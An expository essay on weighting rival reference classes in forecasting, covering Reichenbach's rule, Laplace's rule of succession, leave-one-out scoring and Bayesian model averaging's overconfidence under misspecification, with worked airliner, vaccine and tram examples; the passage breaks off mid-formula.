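# Weighting rival reference classes by Bayesian model averaging and stacking

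## Why several reference classes must be weighted

A reference class is a group of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to the current case to count as evidence about it. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event occurred, or the event's frequency per year. A forecaster who starts from a base rate and sets aside the inner workings of the case takes an outside view. An inside view works from the details, such as by adding up the steps of a project to estimate when it will end. Almost every case belongs to many reference classes with different base rates, so a forecaster must decide how much weight to give each one. Bayesian model averaging and stacking, two statistical methods for combining the predictions of several models, can set these weights if the forecaster treats each reference class as a model.

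Suppose an insurer wants the probability that a particular airliner will crash in the coming year. The aircraft belongs to the class of all airliners, the class of its own model, and the class of aircraft of that model flown by its current operator. In this hypothetical example, there have been 20 crashes in 20,000 aircraft-years for all airliners, 6 in 2,000 for the model, and none in 50 for the model with this operator, so the base rates are 0.1%, 0.3% and zero per year. The insurer still doesn't know what to charge, even though all three counts are correct, because each class gives a different rate.

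### Why the narrowest class is not the answer

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, a name given by the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach. Reichenbach's rule, quoted in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction* (Williamson, 2022), is to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled" and, where two classes overlap, to use their common members. The rule is appealing because the members of a narrower class share more with the case.

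The operator's record is also small, at only 50 aircraft-years. If its aircraft crashed at the aircraft model's rate of 0.3% a year, 50 aircraft-years would still pass without a crash 86% of the time. At 1% a year, ten times the rate for all airliners, the figure would be 61%. The operator's clean record is therefore very weak evidence that it is safe. If the insurer narrows the class again, to the single aircraft, the base rate is necessarily zero, because nobody insures an airliner that has already crashed. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, make the general point using life insurance. Nobody else is identical to the applicant in every way, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her, and there are many ways to choose them.

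Reichenbach's rule allows for this difficulty by requiring "reliable" statistics, but it doesn't specify how many cases are enough. The rule also doesn't help when there are no data for the class where the others overlap. Roth and Tolbert discuss an old puzzle about a rodeo where 99% of those attending failed to pay, but only 10% of the Boy Scouts and a third of the Canadians did. Alfred is the only person there who is both a Canadian and a former Boy Scout, so the narrowest class contains only him. The wider classes give a probability of 99%, 10% or 33% that he failed to pay.

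Williamson adds a logical difficulty. Suppose that 17% of 21-year-olds get a cough in a given year, as do 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis. If the forecaster knows only that a man is 21, the rule gives a probability of 0.17 that he gets a cough. If the forecaster also knows that he has tuberculosis, it gives 0.97. If the forecaster knows instead that he doesn't have tuberculosis, the rule falls back on 0.17, because there are no separate statistics for that group. But the first figure has to be a weighted average of the other two. If s is the probability that the man has tuberculosis, then 0.17 = 0.97s + 0.17(1 − s), which holds only when s is zero. The problem arises because the 17% rate already includes people with tuberculosis, who cough more than average, so the rate among everyone else must be lower than 17%. Williamson proposes a non-standard form of Bayesianism as a solution.

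### The problem as a choice among models

In a trial, each side can choose the reference class that suits its case. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) describes a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the exposure doubled her risk. She proposes women under fifty with no family history of cancer as the reference class, because she wants a low background risk. The defendant points out that she smokes, which places her in a class with a higher background risk. Both classes are plausible, and a jury cannot choose between them by intuition.

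Cheng proposed treating the choice of a class as what statisticians call model selection. He illustrates this with a plot of students' grades against their hours of study. A straight line may miss a real curve in the data. A fourth-degree polynomial overfits, meaning that it follows chance variation in the sample so closely that it predicts new students' grades badly. A very narrow reference class resembles the polynomial because it is defined by so many attributes that chance results in a few cases look like a pattern. A very broad class resembles a line that is too simple. Statisticians already have criteria for this trade-off, such as the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalizes it for each adjustable parameter. Cheng thought that courts could use such criteria to compare the classes before them.

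He conceded that nobody knows how to find the single best model of a phenomenon, but argued that a court only has to decide which of the parties' proposals is better. That seems right for a court, but a forecaster has no opposing parties to propose the reference classes and doesn't have to choose only one.

The mathematician James Franklin thought a simpler branch of statistics would serve better. His reply, *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010), defines a feature as relevant if it correlates with the outcome and does not merely repeat the information in other features. The ideal reference class contains the cases that share every relevant feature with the case at hand. His main example is Charles Shonubi, a heroin smuggler whose sentence depended on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips. The court based its estimate on Nigerian smugglers caught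 at the same airport in the same period. It could in principle have used toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge, since Shonubi worked as one, but there was no reason to think that his job was related to how much heroin he carried.

Franklin's answer removes many silly classes, but it runs into the insurer's difficulty again when there are many relevant features, because their intersection may hold too few cases. In his example, a surveillance video shows 18 of 20 cars running a red light. The estimate for the next car is 90%, but with 20 cars a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, and the uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases. When the intersection is too small or empty, the forecaster has to use wider classes that share some of the features, and these may conflict. If 99% of Texans are millionaires and 1% of philosophers are,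 what is the probability that a Texan philosopher is one? Franklin calls this problem "unsolved" and warns that any combination of two such estimates is unreliable.

Franklin also doubted that having few parameters is a virtue in itself, and this part of his reply turned out to matter more for weighting. "Prediction is what counts", he wrote, and he pointed to cross-validation, in which the statistician leaves out a data point and checks how well the remaining points predict it. If past cases with known outcomes are available, the forecaster can test reference classes in the same way, by checking how well each class would have predicted those outcomes.

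### From one class to several

Forecasters had meanwhile concluded that nobody has to choose a single reference class. In *Model Combination and Adjustment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Muehlhauser (2013) describes "reference class tennis", in which each side of a dispute insists on its own class and the argument goes no further. He recommends using several classes and weighting them by their relevance. People do this when they choose a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. They consult online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own past experience with the cuisine, and give most weight to whichever has been the best guide before. Muehlhauser also suggests replacing the phrase "the outside view" with "an outside view", because "the" obscures the fact that someone has chosen a reference class.

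A weight has to reflect both a class's relevance and its number of cases. Suppose the airliner is due to depart tomorrow and a passenger wants the probability that it leaves late. Of the last 1,000 departures from the airport, 20% were late, compared with 40% of the last 30 by this airline on this route. A standard recipe weights each class by 1/(m² + p(1 − p)/n), where p is the base rate, n is the number of cases, and m is the passenger's guess at how far the true rate for this flight may lie from the true rate for the class. With m at 10 percentage points for the airport and 5 for the route, the weights are nearly equal and the combined forecast is 30%. The route is the closer match, but it gets no more weight than the airport because it has only 30 flights.

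The weakness of this method is that m is a guess. If the passenger sets the airport's m at 5 points, the forecast falls to 24%; at 20 points, it rises to 36%. The passenger can't tell from the two counts which guess is right. This is the main reason to estimate the weights from a track record where one exists.

Some forecasters think weights are the wrong place to start. In August 2020 a LessWrong user asked, in *By what metric do you judge a reference class*, how anyone can judge a class when it is nearly always possible to pick one that gives the desired result. Manheim (2020) answered with examples in *Multitudinous outside views*. To forecast whether Kim Jong-un will stay alive, one could use North Korean men aged 37, his own family, or dictators of small nuclear powers who remember what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme. The last class seems the most apt, but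 it has no other members. Manheim argued that "models induce reference classes". A demographer and a political scientist see different similarities because they have different theories of what keeps a dictator alive.

One reader replied that the real task was to weight the classes rationally, but objected that the list of possible classes has no clear boundary. For a forecast of Tesla's share price, every subset of stocks over every set of dates is a candidate, and other facts could define still more. This makes it hard to assign sensible prior probabilities to the classes. Forecasters also consider only the classes that past experience brings to mind, so their list is biased before they assign any weights.

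Manheim answered that weights are better than nothing, but that the forecaster first needs a useful model of the process. For example, someone who models share prices as a random walk will collect past volatilities instead of past prices, and the choice of reference class then matters much less.

This is good advice where it applies, but it does not remove the need for weights. Manheim's forecaster still has to decide which other stocks are similar enough for their volatility to count, so the reference class problem remains, even though volatility is a better quantity to measure. For some questions, such as the lifespan of dictators, he doubts that reference classes are nearly as useful. The objection does show that weights are always relative to the classes listed, because a method that divides 100% among four classes will do so even if all four are poor.

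### How to combine forecasts and how to score them

The simplest way to apply weights is the linear pool, a weighted arithmetic average of probabilities in which no weight is negative and the weights sum to one:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

If the insurer gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to all airliners, the model and the operator's own fleet, the pooled probability of a crash is 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.003 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.0014, or 0.14% a year. A linear pool always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts in it.

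Other formulas lack that property. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn proposes that when two overlapping classes have rates r₁ and r₂, and no data exist on the overlap, the probability should be r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)). Rates of 60% and 40% give 50%, as they would under an equal-weight average, but two rates of 80% give 94%, because the formula treats them as separate pieces of evidence that reinforce each other. It also treats 50% as the neutral point, which is a serious drawback for rare events. Crash rates of 0.1% and 0.3% combine to about three in a million, far below either rate.

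To set weights from a track record, the forecaster also needs a way to score the forecasts. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. It is never above zero, and higher is better. In the long run, stating the true probability gives the best average log score. The sum of the scores across cases is the logarithm of the probability that the forecasts gave to the whole record. With natural logarithms, the insurer's forecasts score as follows.

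| Forecast | Crash probability per year | Score for a safe year | Score for a crash | Total for 1,000 aircraft-years with two crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All airliners | 0.1% | −0.0010 | −6.91 | −14.81 |
| Same model | 0.3% | −0.0030 | −5.81 | −14.62 |
| Same model and operator | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Linear pool | 0.14% | −0.0014 | −6.57 | −14.54 |

The operator's fleet has the best score until the first crash, after which no later success can repair its score. The pool scores better than every class in it, even though one of them failed completely, so choosing the single best class would have produced a worse score.

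A good score over many cases does not guarantee a good prediction for the next one. Roth and Tolbert argue that statistics can largely resolve the reference class problem for systems that make predictions about many people. If two models disagree widely over a sizeable group, that group is itself a reference class, and its observed outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong and how to correct it. They see no such remedy for a single prediction. Weights based on a track record therefore also depend on a judgement that the case at hand resembles those in the record.

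A forecaster who wants such weights must make four decisions in order. The first is what forecast each class gives, since a raw base rate of zero can ruin an otherwise useful class. The second is the choice of scored cases, which are the cases with known outcomes used to compare all the classes. The third is which rule turns the scores into weights. The fourth is what to do when the scored cases are few, because a single crash can then change which class does better. In the insurer's record, the same-model class beats the class of all airliners by 0.2 with two crashes in 1,000 aircraft-years but loses by 0.9 with one.

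## Turning each class into a forecast that past cases can score

To compare reference classes on their track records, a forecaster needs a probability from each class for every case in the comparison. A candidate model is a reference class together with a rule that produces those probabilities. The simplest rule is to forecast the raw base rate, but this would give the insurer's operator, which had no crashes in 50 aircraft-years, an unusable forecast of zero.

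### Forecasts for yes-or-no outcomes

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession avoids forecasts of zero. Suppose the event occurred in s of a class's m cases. The forecaster treats the true rate p as unknown and starts from a uniform prior, under which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of seeing s events and m − s non-events in a given order is p^s × (1 − p)^(m − s). Bayes' theorem turns this into a distribution over p, known as a beta distribution, and its mean is the forecast for the next case:

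(s + 1) / (m + 2)

This is the base rate that the class would have with two extra "virtual" cases, one with the event and one without. Statisticians call the underlying model beta-binomial. Laplace's example, which the philosopher of science John D. Norton discusses, was the sunrise. If the sun has risen on each of n past days, the probability that it rises tomorrow is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches one but never reaches it. The usual derivation involves an infinite series of cases, which no reference class contains. In a history of the rule, Zabell (1989) argues that the infinite series is unnecessary and works from a finite version.

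Laplace's rule has its own weakness when events are rare. It gives the insurer's operator a crash probability of 1/52, or 1.9% a year, about 18 times the rule's forecast for all airliners. The operator has never had a crash, yet it looks like the most dangerous class. This happens because the uniform prior implies a 50% chance of a crash in the first year, and 50 safe years are too few to bring that estimate down far enough.

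The forecaster can fix this by choosing the virtual cases more carefully. If the initial probability is 1/N and rests on v virtual events, the forecast becomes (s + v)/(m + vN). Laplace's rule sets v = 1 and N = 2. If the insurer instead starts from the rate for all airliners, 1 in 1,000, and uses one virtual event, the forecast for the operator is 1/1,050, or 0.095%. The safe record now lowers the forecast slightly, as it should.

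### Forecasts for waiting times

Some questions ask when an event will happen, so the forecaster needs a probability for every possible waiting time. The usual approach divides time into trials, such as years, and gives the event a probability of 1/N in the first trial. With one virtual event, the probability falls to 1/(N + 1) after one trial without the event, 1/(N + 2) after two, and so on. The chance that the event doesn't happen in any of the first n trials is therefore

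(N − 1)/N × N/(N + 1) × … × (N + n − 2)/(N + n − 1) = (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n)

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance is exactly one half when n = N − 1, so N − 1 is the median waiting time. Davidson used this model in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, to forecast when artificial general intelligence might be developed.

The median makes it easy to turn a reference class into a forecast. Suppose researchers are trying to develop a vaccine for a disease, and 20% of similar diseases had a vaccine within 15 years of the first serious attempt. The probability of still having no vaccine after 15 years, (N − 1)/(N − 1 + 15), must then equal 0.8, so N − 1 = 60. If half of the diseases in a second class had a vaccine within 10 years, that class gives N − 1 = 10.

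When Laplace's rule is applied to time, its answer depends on the unit chosen. A first-trial probability of one half implies a 91% chance of success within ten years if a trial is a year, but 99% if it is a month. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) proposed a modification to correct this in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*. The waiting-time formula also avoids the problem if the forecaster fixes the median, because the answer then depends only on the ratio of n to N − 1, which is the same in months as in years. The median should come from evidence about similar cases. As Davidson notes in *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, giving the first time step a 50% chance typically overstates the probability of unprecedented events.

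The number of virtual events, v, determines how quickly the forecast falls when the event doesn't occur. If the probability starts at 1/N, it falls to 1/(N + n/v) after n trials without the event. If it starts at 1/100, then 100 such trials reduce it to 1/110 with ten virtual events, 1/200 with one, and 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. A high number suits a class whose members closely resemble each other and the target, since the forecaster can be confident about the rate. A lower number is better for a mixed class. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1 for his own question, but acknowledged that he based this partly on which updates seemed reasonable to him.

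### Scoring a case that has not finished

A waiting-time forecast can be scored before the event happens. If the disease still has no vaccine after 40 years, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the class gave to 40 years without one. The class with a median of 60 years gave this a probability of 60/100, for a score of −0.51. The class with a median of 10 years gave it 10/50, for a score of −1.61, which is worse but doesn't refute the class.

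These probabilities allow for the forecaster's uncertainty about the rate. If the forecaster had instead treated the second class's first-year probability of 1/11 as a known constant, the chance of 40 years without a vaccine would have been only 2%, and the class would have scored much lower.

We score each class on a finished case by the probability it gave to the event happening in the year it did. With one virtual event, the probability that the event first happens in trial n is (N − 1)/((N + n − 2)(N + n − 1)). Suppose a second disease got its vaccine in year 15. The class with the longer median gave this a probability of 1.1% and the class with the shorter median gave it 1.7%, so the shorter-median class leads by 0.43 on this case. Over both diseases, the longer-median class leads by 0.67.

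If the forecaster had looked only at diseases that now have vaccines, the wrong class would have scored best. This is a common risk, because lists of past projects tend to contain the ones that succeeded. Leaving out unfinished cases favours classes that predict short waits.

### Why every class must face the same cases

Rival classes can't be compared by how well each one's base rate fits its own members, as the insurer's classes show. When each base rate is scored on its own class's records, the log scores are about −158 for all airliners, −41 for the same model, and zero for the same model and operator. The class of all airliners scores worst mainly because it has 20,000 aircraft-years to predict, while the class for the same model and operator has 50. This last class scores perfectly because it has no crashes, so its base rate of zero fits its record exactly.

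Dividing by the number of cases doesn't solve the problem. The class of all airliners then scores −0.008 per aircraft-year and the class of the same model scores −0.020. All airliners score higher because crashes are rarer among them, and a rarer event is easier to predict on average. The difference doesn't show which class gives the better forecast for the aircraft the insurer is considering. Statistical models can be compared by likelihood, the probability they give to a set of data, only when the data are the same.

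The forecaster therefore needs one set of scored cases that every candidate model must predict. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) compare models this way in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, where each model gives a predictive probability for every observation in a single list. A class gets credit for describing its own members well only if this helps it predict the scored cases.

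A candidate model can give different forecasts for different scored cases. To test the same-model class, the insurer would base each scored aircraft's forecast on the record of that aircraft model. This tests the practice of relying on the aircraft model, so the result can apply to an aircraft whose model wasn't among those scored.

### Leave-one-out prediction

Some scored cases will also be members of a reference class. If such a case helped set the class's forecast, the class gets another unfair advantage, because the forecast has already used the outcome it is meant to predict. *Chapter 16 Cross-validation*, from a textbook on Bayesian statistics, explains that scoring a model on the observations used to estimate its parameters overestimates how well it will predict future data.

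The solution is leave-one-out prediction, in which the forecaster predicts each case from all the others. This is the form of cross-validation that Franklin described, and *Cross-validation FAQ* (Vehtari, 2020) lists model comparison among the uses of cross-validation. Leave-one-out prediction can require refitting a complicated model once for every case, which Yao and his co-authors avoid by using an approximation. With a reference class, the forecaster only has to subtract the omitted case from the class's totals.

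Laplace's rule gives a class with 4 events in 38 cases a forecast of 5/40, or 12.5%. To score one of the 4 events, the forecaster removes it, which leaves 3 events in 37 cases and a forecast of 4/39, or 10.3%. To score a case without the event, the forecaster removes that case, which leaves 4 events in 37 cases and a forecast of 5/39, or 12.8%. Each removal moves the forecast away from that case's outcome. If the scored case was never a member of the class, the forecast stays at 12.5%.

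The total correction is close to the penalty in the Akaike information criterion, which Cheng suggested for courts. The class's raw base rate of 4/38 scores −12.79 on its own 38 cases. The criterion deducts 1 for the one adjustable parameter, which gives −13.79, and leave-one-out prediction gives −13.77. The two results should be close, because the methods become equivalent in large samples when the model uses its best-fitting parameters.

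A single case matters much more in smaller classes. A class with one event in three cases gives a forecast of 40%, but leaving out the case with the event lowers the forecast for that case to 25%.

### Where the scored cases come from

A forecaster can score forecasts against the target's own history or against similar cases that have already resolved. Each source requires an assumption about the target, which statisticians express in terms of exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable if swapping their labels would not change the forecaster's probabilities, so that nothing known in advance sets one apart from another. In *When LOO and other cross-validation approaches are valid* (2018), Aki Vehtari advises asking what is exchangeable before relying on leave-one-out scores.

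The target's own history is usually a run of years without the event. Those years are relevant because they concern the target itself, but using them assumes that the coming years will resemble them or differ only in ways the candidate models allow for. If an aircraft has just received new engines, its safe years with the old ones may be a poor guide to its future safety.

A history without events also favours whichever class has the lowest forecast, even if that forecast is far too low, but the advantage is usually slight. With one virtual event, a class that starts at 1% a year gives 50 years without an event a probability of 66%, compared with 95% for a class that starts at 0.1%. The second probability is only 1.4 times the first, although the starting forecasts differ by a factor of ten.

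The score also depends on whether the forecaster treats such a history as one case or many. In the vaccine example, the classes gave 40 years without a vaccine probabilities of 60% and 20%. If the forecaster instead scores each year by leave-one-out prediction, each forecast already takes account of the other 39 years without a vaccine. The product of the 40 forecasts is then 67% for the first class and 45% for the second, a much smaller gap. Treating the history as one unfinished case is better here because it tests what each class implied before the waiting began.

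Resolved cases of a similar kind can include both outcomes, so they can show that a forecast is too low as well as too high. Using them requires a stronger assumption, that the classes that predicted those cases well will also predict the target well. Someone forecasting a new vaccine might score the classes on earlier vaccines, but if the new disease is unusually difficult, the class that scored best may predict the new vaccine poorly.

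The resolved cases may also be less independent than they appear. If one laboratory developed ten of the vaccines and we leave out only one, the other nine still provide evidence of how good the laboratory was. If the target comes from a different laboratory, leaving out all ten at once is a fairer test. Vehtari calls this leave-one-group-out cross-validation.

### Why many predictions can settle what one cannot

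With enough scored cases, a forecaster can use Roth and Tolbert's method to correct the models as well as compare them. Their example is a hospital with two models for the probability that a patient will be readmitted within 12 weeks. Suppose one model predicts 30% for 1,000 patients and the other predicts 10%. Because the predictions differ by 20 points, at least one must be wrong by 10 points or more, whatever the actual rate. If 28% of these patients return, the second model was 18 points too low, and the hospital can raise that model's predictions for the group.

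Their general procedure collects the cases where two models' predictions differ by more than a chosen margin. It splits these cases by which model's prediction is higher, since errors in opposite directions could otherwise cancel out. In the larger group, the average outcome must be far from at least one model's average prediction. The procedure corrects that model and repeats the comparison. Each correction reduces the corrected model's average squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. The two models then nearly agree on nearly all cases.

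The amount of data needed depends on how closely the models must agree, not on how many facts the hospital records about each patient. In Roth and Tolbert's illustration, about 34,000 cases are enough for the models to agree within 5 percentage points on 95% of patients, with 95% confidence, if their initial squared error is at most 0.1. The calculation omits constant factors, so it indicates only the rough scale.

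None of this determines the probability for a particular patient. She will either return or not, and forecasts of 10% and 30% both allow for either outcome. The 30% forecast's log score will be 1.10 higher than the 10% forecast's if she returns and 0.25 lower if she doesn't. That is some evidence about the models, but it is available only after the decision about her care. Even when the models agree on 95% of patients, she may be among the other 5%. If they do agree about her, they may still share an error that disappears in the group average.

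Most disputes over reference classes resemble the single-patient case. The forecaster has one target and perhaps a few dozen resolved cases. That is enough to compare the classes but far too few to reconcile them in this way.

### A running example with two classes

An invented example makes the methods for setting weights easier to compare. A city wants the probability that a planned tram line will open more than a year late. Class A contains 48 road projects in the same country, 4 of which opened that late, so Laplace's rule gives 5/50, or 10%. Class B contains 48 underground railways abroad, 19 of which opened that late, so the rule gives 20/50, or 40%.

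The scored cases are 40 completed tram lines, of which 10 opened more than a year late. None of them belongs to either class, so the two forecasts stay at 10% and 40% even when a scored case is left out.

| Class | Forecast | Score for each late line | Score for each other line | Total for 40 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: road projects | 10% | −2.30 | −0.11 | −26.19 |
| B: underground railways | 40% | −0.92 | −0.51 | −24.49 |

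The 40 tram lines could form a third class, with a forecast of 11/42, or 26%. The example leaves this class out so that neither candidate has the right rate, which is when the choice of method matters most. In practice, scored cases are often too varied to make one useful class.

Both forecasts miss the observed rate of 25% by 15 points, but class B scores better by 1.70. It scores 1.39 higher than class A on each late line and 0.41 lower on each of the others, so its total gain on the 10 late lines exceeds its total loss on the other 30.

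## Bayesian model averaging and its failure when no class is the true model

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is a linear pool in which each class's weight is the probability that the class is the true model. The forecaster first gives every class a prior weight, which is its probability before looking at the scored cases. Bayes' theorem then multiplies each prior weight by the class's marginal likelihood, the probability that the class gave to all the scored cases together. With π for the prior weight and L for the marginal likelihood, the weight of class k is

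w_k = π_k L_k / (π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + π_K L_K)

where the denominator makes the weights sum to one. If a model has unknown parameters, L averages over its prior for them, and the weights can depend heavily on that prior. The two classes in the tram example have fixed forecasts of 10% and 40% and no such parameters, so the logarithm of L is simply the class's total score.

The record of 10 late lines in 40 has a probability of about 4 in a trillion under class A and about 23 in a trillion under class B. Both are tiny because any particular sequence of 40 outcomes is unlikely, and only their ratio matters. Class B's score is 1.70 higher, so with equal prior weights the odds are e^1.70, or about 5.5 to 1, in its favour. The resulting weights are 0.155 for A and 0.845 for B, and the pooled forecast is 0.155 × 10% + 0.845 × 40%, or about 35%.

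The economist Edward Leamer set out the basic approach to Bayesian model averaging (BMA) in a 1978 book, but it spread only in the 1990s, when new computing methods made it practical. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, made the usual case for it. They argued that analysts tend to pick one model and proceed as if it had generated the data, which makes them overconfident. Averaging, by contrast, accounts for uncertainty about which model to use. BMA predicted new data better in their examples, although the gain could be small. In one, 81% of the liver patients whom BMA classed as high-risk died, compared with 75% and 72% for two methods that select a single model. The statistician David Draper, in a comment published with the paper, pointed out that each figure had a standard error of 5 or 6 percentage points.

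### When BMA is the right method

BMA is optimal if one of the candidate models generated the data and the prior weights are right. Suppose that, in a large number of cities, tram lines open late 10% of the time in half the cities and 40% of the time in the other half. Among the cities where 10 of the first 40 lines were late, about 85% will be of the second kind, and the next line will be late in about 35% of them. A forecaster who knew only this could not make a better forecast than 35%.

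Statisticians call this situation M-closed, where M stands for the list of models. It is one of three cases in a classification that Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, credits to José Bernardo and Adrian Smith. In an M-complete problem, the forecaster can write down a model that she believes but leaves it off the list for a practical reason. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives the amount of computation required as an example. In an M-open problem, no model on the list generated the data, and nobody can write down the process that did.

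Weighting reference classes is nearly always an M-open problem. For class B to be the true model, tram lines would have to open late exactly as often as underground railways abroad, and nobody who proposes class B believes that. Its proponents claim only that underground railways are similar enough to be informative. Yao sees little reason to think that even a very flexible model is true, outside rare settings such as computer simulations.

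### More cases can make the forecast worse

Suppose a quarter of tram lines open late in the long run, and the city keeps adding scored cases at that rate. BMA then gives the following results.

| Scored lines | Late lines | Odds for class B | Weight of class B | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 0.54 | 26% |
| 40 | 10 | 5.5 to 1 | 0.85 | 35% |
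| 80 | 20 | 30 to 1 | 0.97 | 39% |
| 400 | 100 | 24 million to 1 | 1.00 | 40% |

The forecast is exactly right before any cases come in, because equal weights happen to give 25%, but it gets worse as evidence accumulates. After 400 lines, the city is practically certain of a forecast 15 points too high, even though its own record shows the true frequency.

The reason lies in how the log odds grow. Let f be the true frequency and q a class's forecast. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log score per case that the forecaster loses by using q instead of f:

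D = f ln(f/q) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − q))

D is zero when q equals f and positive otherwise. At a true frequency of 25%, D is 0.092 for class A and 0.050 for class B. After n cases, the log odds in favour of class B are therefore about 0.042n, so the odds grow exponentially. Even a small constant difference in D eventually drives the weight of the nearer class to one.

Statisticians have known the general result since the 1960s. Jewson (2026) reviews it in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* for a single model with unknown parameters, where the posterior concentrates on the parameter value closest to the truth in KL divergence. He adds that more data reduce the effect of a poor prior but generally do not correct a wrong model.

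Jewson also describes a justification for Bayes' rule that does not assume any model is true. The rule gives the distribution that minimizes the sum of the average loss under that distribution, where loss is the negative log score, and the distribution's KL divergence from the prior. This makes the rule a reasonable compromise between fitting the data and staying close to one's initial beliefs.

This justification explains why BMA concentrates its weight on one of the tram classes. Over 400 lines, class A's loss is 261.9 and class B's is 244.9. Moving from equal weights to class B alone lowers the average loss by 8.5 and raises the second quantity by at most ln 2, or 0.69, so class B gets practically all the weight. Neither quantity measures how well the pooled forecast performs. An equal-weight pool would have had a loss of 224.9, which is 20 lower than class B's, but BMA does not use the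 pool's loss to set the weights.

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, explained the same behaviour by what BMA is designed to do. Pedro Domingos had compared several ways of combining models on benchmark data, found that BMA did worst, and suggested that it might be flawed. Minka replied that BMA is "soft model selection". It assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data, and it spreads weight across hypotheses only while the data leave it uncertain which one did.

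Minka's example has three overlapping circles. A point belongs to the target category if it lies inside at least two of them, and each circle is a hypothesis about which points belong. An equal vote among the three classifies every point correctly. But the circles are placed slightly asymmetrically, so one fits slightly better than the others. As the sample grows, BMA shifts its weight to that circle and becomes less accurate. Minka notes that this would happen even if the error rates were 20% and 19.99%.

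### Certainty about equally wrong classes

Suppose instead that 22.6% of tram lines open late. Classes A and B are then equally far from the truth in KL divergence, so neither is expected to gain on the other. Their weights can still move far from one half, because each late line multiplies the odds for class B by 4 and each other line divides them by 1.5. The log odds therefore follow a random walk, with a standard deviation of about 0.75 times the square root of the number of cases. After 100 lines the standard deviation is 7.5, which corresponds to odds of about 1,800 to 1.

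Which class gets more weight depends on chance. If 20 of the 100 lines are late, the odds are 111 to 1 for class A. If 26 are late, the odds are 420 to 1 for class B. Both counts are well within the normal range when 22.6 late lines are expected. More than half of such 100-line records will give one class a weight above 99%, and about 85% of 1,000-line records will. The forecast is then close to either 10% or 40%.

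The problem is milder in smaller records. If 8 of the city's 40 lines had been late instead of 10, the observed frequency would have fallen by only 5 points, but the odds would have been 6.6 to 1 for class A and the forecast would have been 14% instead of 35%. Even if the true frequency is 25%, which makes class B the better class, the odds favor class A in about 44% of records of 40 lines.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, worked out when this happens. Their simplest case is a fair coin and two models, which give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The tosses contain no information about which model is better. For any number of tosses, both models keep a posterior probability between 1% and 99% only if the number of heads is within 5 of half the tosses, which happens in 27% of datasets with 1,000 tosses, 9% with 10,000 and under 1% with a million.

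They also compared models that are not quite equally wrong and found that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". If the first model gives heads a probability of 0.42 instead of 0.4, it is closer to the truth, and its posterior probability must approach 1 as the number of tosses grows. With 1,000 tosses, however, the worse model still gets a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. The share of such datasets stays above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611.

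This happens only when the two models err in opposite directions. When Yang and Zhu compared 0.4 with 0.42, both too low, the weight went to the better model. This failure is a problem for forecasters because classes on either side of the truth are the ones most worth pooling. Their errors partly cancel, but only if each class keeps some weight.

### Evidence from real applications

Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian methods for inferring evolutionary trees from DNA often give one tree a probability close to 100%. The first such analysis covered five species of great apes and gave its preferred tree a probability of 0.9999 from 739 positions in the DNA. When biologists changed the model of evolution or the set of species, later analyses sometimes gave conflicting trees probabilities close to 100%, so at least some of that certainty had to be spurious.

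To reproduce the effect, they simulated DNA from four species that were all equally related to one another. They then compared three trees, each of which pairs the species differently, so all three were equally wrong. The comparison also relied on the false assumption that every position in the DNA evolves at the same rate. They simulated 1,000 datasets of each sequence length. One tree got more than 99% of the posterior probability in 8% of the datasets with the shortest sequences and in 97% of those with the longest.

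In another simulation, one of the three trees was correct, but two of the species were only slightly closer to each other than to the rest, and the assumption about rates was still wrong. A wrong tree received more than 99% of the posterior probability in 3.8% of datasets with 1,000 positions, 16.6% with 10,000, 9.7% with 100,000, and 0% with a million.

These simulations show that the mechanism can produce false certainty, but not how often it does so in published work. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) reanalysed two well-known applications. The first was an economic model by Frank Smets and Raf Wouters, the usual starting point for central bank models. Smets and Wouters had compared their base model with eight variants, one of which had a probability of 99%.

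Oelrich and colleagues used the bootstrap, which creates new datasets by drawing at random from the original with replacement, to test how stable this result was. They drew blocks of consecutive periods to preserve the links between one period and the next. In 35% of 1,000 such datasets, one model had a probability above 99%, but the favoured model varied among five of the nine. Smets and Wouters had gone on to use the base model, which had a probability of only 1%.

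The second application concerned how three brain regions interact when people hear intelligible speech. The original analysis gave a probability of 100%, after rounding, to the hypothesis that the signal enters through one region. Oelrich and colleagues drew new samples of subjects from data on 25 subjects. Most of the samples with strong evidence favoured the same region, but a noticeable share gave conclusive support to a different one.

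They also derived what makes the log odds unstable. For two linear regression models that assume the same noise variance σ², and have equal prior weights, the variance of the log odds from one dataset to another is

r d²/σ² + r² h²/2

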